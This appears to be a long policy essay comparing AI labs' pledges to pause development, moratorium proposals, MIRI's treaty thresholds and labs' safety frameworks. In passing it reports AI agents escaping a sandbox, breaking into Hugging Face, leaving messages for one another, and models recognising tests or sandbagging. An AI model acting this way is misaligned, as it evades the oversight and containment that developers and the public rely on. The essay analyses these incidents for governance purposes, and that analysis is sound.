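Amodei's promise was more open-ended. "We will slow down as much as necessary," he said, to make sure that everything Anthropic releases is actually safe. He set no maximum delay and did not make the promise depend on anyone else. But it covers only releases, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any release. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models since they first called for pacing. Those releases broke no promise, which shows that pacing still allows a lot of ordinary business.

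Altman also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports a similar appeal for developers to avoid building systems unless they can adequately assure that the systems are aligned, safe and possible for people to monitor. Both appeals would require a lab to show in advance that its system is safe, whereas most of the other statements would let it continue until someone found a problem.

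Altman added that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. If he meant this literally, nobody could train anything, because, as Amodei says, the risk is never precisely zero. But there is a good argument that 0.1% is too high. If each new frontier model had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 100 models would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An industry that trains many models can therefore reach a cumulative risk of about 10% within a few years. An "extremely strong case" would have to justify far more than 99.9% confidence in each model, and it is doubtful that anybody's tests are good enough for that.

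Both men also wanted governments to act. Altman asked for common testing standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing information about them. Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were right and that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI development or constraining it with new global governance.

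The American government therefore opposed the global part of Amodei's plan within two weeks of its publication. It later moved somewhat closer to his position. Amodei wrote in November that its White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the hotline with China is a modest start on international coordination.

### Earlier promises to stop

OpenAI made a promise of this kind before the current argument began, in its 2018 charter. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting"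 that project. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

This pledge is unusual because OpenAI would stop competing, but its staff would help build the same technology somewhere else. The clause also gives a probability and a period of time, and none of the 2026 statements has either. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close enough to success. OpenAI could reject even Anthropic, which might seem an obvious candidate, on any of these grounds.

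Later OpenAI documents put more weight on governments and the public. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI said it wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it. In November 2026, it again left society to decide the central question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

The passage closest to the old clause is in *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) wrote in April. He predicted periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not say what would cause such a period or promise to help a rival. He also described the company's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a much weaker language model, as misplaced. He drew a sensible lesson from that episode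 about releasing models gradually, but people who remember a false alarm may be slower to believe later warnings.

In late 2025 Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that works in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. That December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that had the potential to run away from people. On paper this is one of the strictest of the pledges, because it applies during development and the potential for loss of control is a much lower bar than actual loss of control.

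Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a different position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought he would, but he did not offer to pause first.

### Sorting the statements by trigger

The statements depend on three kinds of trigger: what the company believes, whether people are losing control, and whether others also stop or agree to limits. The last column of the table shows what each statement would require of a lab under current conditions.

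| Trigger | Statement | Kind | What it would require tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own belief | Amodei: Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely | Pledge | Nothing, because he believes that it can |
| The company's own belief | Amodei: Anthropic will slow down as much as safe releases require | Pledge | Holding back any model that Anthropic thinks is unsafe |
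| The company's own belief | OpenAI's charter: help a careful rival that is about to reach AGI | Pledge | Nothing, unless OpenAI decides that there is such a rival |
| Loss of human control | Altman and Brockman: rather no superintelligence than lost control | Preference that they call a commitment | Nothing, until OpenAI expects its next step to cost people control |
| Loss of human control | Altman: no training without an extremely strong case for control | Request to all developers | Making that case before the next training run |
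| Loss of human control | Suleyman: no further work on a system that could run away | Pledge | Ending work on any such system |
| Others stopping too | Hassabis: a pause, if everyone else pauses | Preference | Nothing |
| Others agreeing too | Altman and Brockman: shared limits on superintelligence | Request to other labs | Nothing, until the labs agree on a limit |

Five of the eight statements would require no immediate action. That alone doesn't discredit them, since a promise to leave a building if it catches fire also requires nothing on most days. But people usually agree on what a fire is and install alarms to detect one, whereas the labs haven't agreed on what danger would make them stop or how to detect it.

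Altman's rule about training would be the most demanding for labs, since they train models all the time. OpenAI has come close to following it at least once. By its own account, an agent got out of a training sandbox in September, and the company then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while. But under the rule, labs should make the case for control before training, and OpenAI stopped after an escape. Suleyman's pledge would be about as demanding if Microsoft read "potential" strictly. The July agents were able to get out of a sandbox, so any lab with comparable agents and no better sandbox would have to stop developing them.

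If the trigger is a company's own belief, the company can act without waiting for anyone, but outsiders cannot see the belief, and the company has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars not to change it. A loss of control would be easier for outsiders to recognise, at least if it were large, but by then it might be too late for a company to stop anything. Altman's demand for a case in advance is therefore better than a promise to react.

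Other labs stopping is the easiest trigger to check from outside, though secret training would complicate that, and the hardest for any one company to bring about. If the other leaders feel as Hassabis does, each would accept a pause but none would start one, and a government that could stop all the labs at once would face less resistance from them than one might expect. The American government is best placed to do that because most of the leading labs are in its territory, but it told the Security Council that it saw no reason to pause.

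## Supporters of a moratorium: stop first, resume when safety is shown

Supporters of a moratorium think the labs and the American government have the burden of proof backwards. A moratorium is a halt that applies to all developers from the start and lasts for a set time or until somebody passes a test. Its supporters want labs to stop now and resume once someone has shown that the next step is safe, which means stopping would not depend on a company admitting failure.

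Much of their case is about timing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that researchers have no reliable way to predict when AI will become dangerous. A lab that waits for a sign of danger may therefore see it too late. Stopping also gets harder with time. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must not only watch training but also control everyone who runs a copy. Meanwhile, AI chips spread to more places, and governments may begin building secret facilities.

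The July break-in partly supports this argument, because OpenAI did not find out about it until days later. But OpenAI still had time to react, which is roughly what people who prefer conditional promises expect after a warning.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

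The demand was simple because the pause would begin without anyone first finding a dangerous model and would end after six months. That would not be enough time to make AI safe, as the institute acknowledged in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*. It hoped the letter and the pause would help create the political will for longer work. It also cited a precedent in which scientists, before a 1975 conference at Asilomar, halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) because of possible hazards.

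The labs did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to, and that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing. The institute credits the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk, and says UNESCO used it to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. Those are real effects, but the institute is judging its own work, and UNESCO cannot stop a training run.

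### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute published its next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, whose text appears in the announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The signatories set no end date. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

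Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The list later grew to more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In the institute's polling, 64% of people agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo, Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group, but the gap is very large.

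The prohibition is narrower than the pause proposed in 2023 because it does not restrict ordinary AI. The institute says that AI tools could help solve some of the world's most pressing problems. But labs expect to reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, so someone would have to make the difficult decision of which improvements to prohibit.

Like Altman and Brockman, the signatories would rather have no superintelligence than one that takes control away from people. The two sides disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether it can be made safe. OpenAI continues its work, while the signatories would forbid it to take the last steps toward superintelligence. The signatories would also give the public a veto, so even a perfect technical demonstration of safety would not be enough to lift the moratorium.

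### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Their proposal puts numbers on a halt. It measures a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

- Developers may do runs below 10²² FLOP freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

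MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. It also says that GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit on new models is therefore less than a tenth of what the 2023 letter would have allowed.

A fixed limit would not stay strict for long, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run just under the limit could achieve what once took 243 times as much computation. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to stop progress while this research continues.

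Inspectors would find forbidden training by watching the chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. The limit is this low because it would make forbidden training very slow on a small hidden cluster. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for forbidden training. They would need only about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, so a cheat could still secretly do a run that should have had approval. Someone who linked many hidden clusters could go faster, and the treaty would also restrict research into that kind of training.

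The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. Members could put sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its facilities with cyber or military force. Members would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to count on it. They also doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research itself, because an AI capable enough to do it may not be safe to use.

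A critic commenting on *New report*, a post announcing the treaty, objected that the treaty has no good exit plan. The critic argued that it would slow practical safety research and so delay the evidence needed to end the halt. This is a serious problem for a proposal that lets development resume only when safety is shown. Researchers could still study existing models, but they could not check whether their methods work on the more capable ones that people are worried about.

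### What campaigners asked for in 2026

Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. MIRI has since kept asking for the same thing. In an article for The Hill, it urged the American government to lead a global halt on frontier development, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). Under its plan for reaching a halt in stages, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training. The hotline the two countries set up this autumn would fit into the early part of that plan.

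Anthropic seemed to come closer in June, when it wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Many newspapers took this as a call for a pause. So did the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), which mocked the idea by noting that people are still around three years after the 2023 letter and unemployment is only 4.3%. ControlAI, a campaign group on the other side of the debate, replied to the newspapers in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that Anthropic had asked only for the option. It took the vague wording as a sign that companies will not lead a slowdown.

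ControlAI read the sentence correctly. Someone can want a way to shut labs down without wanting to shut them down now. The Internet Governance Project's joke is a somewhat fair criticism of anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but three safe years with weaker models are poor evidence about whether superintelligence would be safe.

Amodei's proposals for regulation that month did not satisfy ControlAI either. Amadori replied in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. A good example of the danger from undeployed models came a month later, when a prototype OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face. By September, some American lawmakers also wanted more than Amodei was asking for. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that they responded to his first essay on pacing by calling for liability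 laws and a ban on superintelligence.

### Conditional statements and moratoriums compared

| | Statements by Huang, Amodei, and Altman and Brockman | 2023 letter | 2025 Statement | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | Development continues | Labs pause at once | Nobody develops superintelligence | Nobody trains above the limit |
| Who carries the burden of proof | Whoever thinks the work is too dangerous | Nobody, for six months | Whoever wants to build superintelligence | Whoever wants to raise the limit |
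| Who decides | The lab itself, where the speaker names anyone | The labs, or governments if labs refuse | Scientists and the public | The United States and China, unanimously |
| Who has to comply | One company, or labs that admit failure | All AI labs | Everyone | All members, who would put pressure on other countries |
| What stops | Anything from superintelligence to the whole lab | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads to superintelligence |
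| What ends the halt | Not stated | Time | Scientific consensus and public support | Reliable alignment methods and controls on misuse, among other things |

As the last row of the table shows, none of the executives explained how a lab that had stopped could start again, perhaps because none of them expects to stop. One of Altman's other statements belongs on the right-hand side of the table because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a moratorium does. He demanded that developers make an extremely strong case for human control before training a model.

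Suppose a lab has trained its most capable model so far. Its tests find no sign that the model would escape or deceive anyone, but they are not good enough to rule out either. Under Huang's call, the lab would continue, because it has not said that containment is impossible. Anthropic would also continue, because the results give it no reason to stop believing in safe AI. OpenAI would continue unless it thought the next step would make people lose control. Under the 2025 Statement, nobody could develop the model further if the next step led to superintelligence, because one lab's clean results fall far short of scientific consensus. Under the treaty, the lab could not have trained the model at all.

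Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such models are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80 of those and never raise a false alarm. The tests would then clear 920 models, of which 900 are safe and 20 are dangerous.

A lab that continues whenever its tests find nothing gets the benefit of 900 safe models and causes 20 disasters. A moratorium prevents the 20 disasters but gives up the 900 safe models. The moratorium is the better choice if one disaster does more than 45 times as much harm as one safe model does good. That seems unlikely for a break-in like the one in July, but it is obviously true for human extinction, which could happen only once.

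If better tests caught 99 of the 100 dangerous models, stopping would be justified only if a disaster were 900 times as bad as a safe model is good. So people who agree about the test results can still disagree about stopping, because they imagine different disasters or trust the tests to different degrees.

### How they answered the lab leaders

MIRI comes close to believing that Huang's condition for shutting labs down is already met. Ten months before his interview, Scher and colleagues wrote that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If that is true, a lab that builds such AI has no way to make it safe. But Huang asked whether labs can contain their experiments, and he wanted the labs themselves to answer. The main practical advantage of a moratorium over his call is that it doesn't depend on labs admitting they can't.

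Amodei's second essay drew detailed replies within days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not one or two. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. It would support resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

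Lifland also estimated what Amodei's measures would achieve. Amodei wants the law to require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
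| Waiting 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also postponed a large training run by six weeks, but Lifland's group estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group's estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic's steps so far delay dangerous capabilities by weeks, while Amodei says the field needs a year or two.

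Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much angrier. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay he thought 85 would have been more accurate. If six more generations of models lead to a point of no return, he calculated, waiting 14 days for each one would delay it by 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic because it assumes all progress stops during the wait, while Lifland estimates a delay of only a few weeks. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

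The metaphor works if the driver has no idea where the edge is. Amodei believes he can see some of the way ahead and that careful driving makes the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. That matters because Anthropic's pledge to stop depends on the same belief.

Supporters of a moratorium also disagree about whether a lab should stop before the others do. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but criticised campaigns that mainly urge people to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a compromise in which one lab would stop training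 frontier models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This proposal is also conditional, but the condition applies to resuming, after the lab has already stopped.

Altman, by contrast, wrote on X that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will still be rapid, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The same report quotes an OpenAI post that is slightly more open to a halt. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

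### Usefulness, benefits and China

Even if Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, that objection no longer applies. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause. The remaining question is whether they would learn more if the models kept improving slowly.

The loss of benefits is a stronger objection. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If so, a 20-year halt could delay many of those cures by a decade or more, and many people would die waiting. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would rule out some valuable uses of AI. They would keep existing models in use and allow specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, which would reduce the loss. But if Amodei is right about the cures, the loss would still be enormous,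 and only a substantial risk of something much worse could justify it.

Enforcement is also risky, because a government that tracks chips and interviews researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current course is worse, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time before getting any benefit.

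Most opponents of a moratorium bring up China. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could say that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but MIRI cannot say the same of its longer halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. This is why they insist on a global agreement. The short lead also makes Lifland's order of events risky, because if it is still six months, a three-month pause for negotiations would use up half of it.

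*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* similarly objects that a pause would push the work to places that had not joined it. One reader replied that this assumes countries cannot agree on arms control for AI. A MIRI memo, updated in October, collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance going back to 2017. They show that China is willing to talk, but it may want a say in the rules without wanting to stop development.

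On 6 December Amodei moved a little towards the moratorium's supporters, having called a pause infeasible and undesirable a week earlier. He wrote that America should not pause without China, and that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low" but "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a worldwide slowdown was more realistic, with democracies holding China back through export controls and better security, and China restraining itself because AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

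Amodei and MIRI now both want someone to ask China to agree to a global pause, but they still disagree about what American labs should do until China answers.

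## What would have to be shown, and who would judge it

Any rule for stopping a lab needs someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The companies have written some of their triggers into safety policies, which are much more specific than what their chief executives say in interviews.

### Who has to prove what

A rule for stopping can put the burden of proof on either side. "Stop if shown unsafe" allows work to continue until someone demonstrates a danger, while "stop unless shown safe" halts work until the developer demonstrates safety. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is inconclusive.

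Suppose a lab will accept at most a 0.1% chance that a model breaks out of its sandbox on any one run, and its tests show only that the true chance is between 0 and 1%. The tests haven't shown the model to be either safe or unsafe, because the true chance could be zero or ten times the limit. The lab would continue under the rule "stop if shown unsafe" but stop under the rule "stop unless shown safe".

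Altman put the burden of proof on developers in his speech to the United Nations. Five days later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

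The effect of such a rule also depends on the standard of proof. "Stop unless shown safe" is a permanent ban if a lab has to prove that nothing can go wrong, but it hardly restricts a lab that only has to report that its tests found nothing. A company that accepts the burden of proof but sets its own standard has therefore given up less than it seems.

### What clean tests can prove

A lab that runs a model 300 times without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

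| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Failures to expect at that rate among 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 120 |
| 300 | About 1% | 12 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.12 |

The last column uses 1,200 agents because METR counted roughly that many in OpenAI's July experiment. A lab with 300 clean runs could start an experiment of that size and still see a dozen agents fail. The true failure rate may be much lower, since the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

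The July agents also violated the assumption that runs are independent. They left messages for one another, so once one found a way out, others could follow. A thousand runs that share a weakness provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Counting clean trials is even less useful for catastrophes. Altman rejected a 0.1% chance of one, and ruling that out by counting alone would take 3,000 clean trials in which a real catastrophe could happen. Nobody should run such trials, so labs test for warning signs instead, such as attempts to leave a sandbox. A strong case for safety therefore also needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model can't do the damage or that the sandbox would hold if the model tried to leave.

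### Models that recognise a test

Tests prove less if a model can tell them apart from real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the highest plausible failure rate in those cases rises from about 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, the results put no upper limit on that rate. Evaluators also do not know what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

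The companies accept that this is a problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out dangerous sabotage, but declines to guarantee it, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI worries about sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says staff should either find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. This precaution is sensible, but it only helps if staff already suspect sandbagging.

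Labs' tests can be unrepresentative even if the model does nothing to distort them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing by Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that published evaluations may not reflect how labs use their models internally, where they have not always switched on the safeguards. Anthropic has said that its Claude models broke into three companies during testing while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Huang's call to close labs was about experiments, and outsiders can learn little about an experimental version with fewer safeguards from a clean result for a released product.

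### The stop clause that Nvidia signed

Two years before Huang's interview, most of the leading labs promised to stop under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining when a severe risk would become intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

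MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that Nvidia, which was not one of the original 16 signatories, had joined along with Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. In his argument with Klein, Huang could have pointed out that the largest labs and his own company had already agreed to stop if they could not make their experiments safe, instead of saying that labs ought to.

On paper, the clause is stronger than most of what executives said in 2026. It covers development as well as release, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But the companies postponed setting the thresholds, agreeing to work them out with governments and others before a summit in France in early 2025. Each company then wrote its own framework. A company that sets a very high threshold, or never concludes that it has crossed one, does not have to stop. The clause also leaves the burden of proof open, because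 it has no rule for a company that is unsure whether its safeguards work.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company said it would have to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 version put the burden of proof on the developer in two ways. It kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", and it required Anthropic to make a positive case that its models were far enough from dangerous capability thresholds.

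Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which it could do without stopping.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The current version, in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

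An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
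| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the situation people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case, though it writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. Amodei's pledge in November made no exception for rivals, but the policy is what Anthropic's staff are supposed to follow.

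The rewrite also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees, must also approve the report. In some cases an outside reviewer must see the full report and comment on it publicly, but the reviewer cannot overrule Anthropic.

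### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's framework is blunter about when development must stop. The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI improving itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

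A company can specify a safeguard just by writing it down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough during development, but OpenAI decides what is enough. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board provides oversight. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In one way that made the clause stricter, because until OpenAI specified them, the framework only allowed it to stop.

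The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's approach because a rival must act first.

Google DeepMind's similar *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model would pose a serious risk without extra safeguards. In the February 2025 version, Google described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

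All three companies therefore allowed themselves to continue if their rivals did, although the Seoul clause has no such exception. They could argue that this is consistent with the clause, because the commitments let each company define which risks are intolerable.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement. Anthropic based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

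The policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

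Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would be an improvement of 9^1.97, or about 76 times, in a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers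 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and wording. Any yes-or-no trigger that depends on measuring the pace of research will leave room for argument about whether it has been met, and the company makes the final decision.

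Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company must:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or from models
- test the alignment of its models systematically
- get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
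- publish risk reports on all of this, subject to outside review

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are far more demanding at this point. A developer should make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a powerful state nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. This is close to "stop unless shown safe", but Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard on its own.

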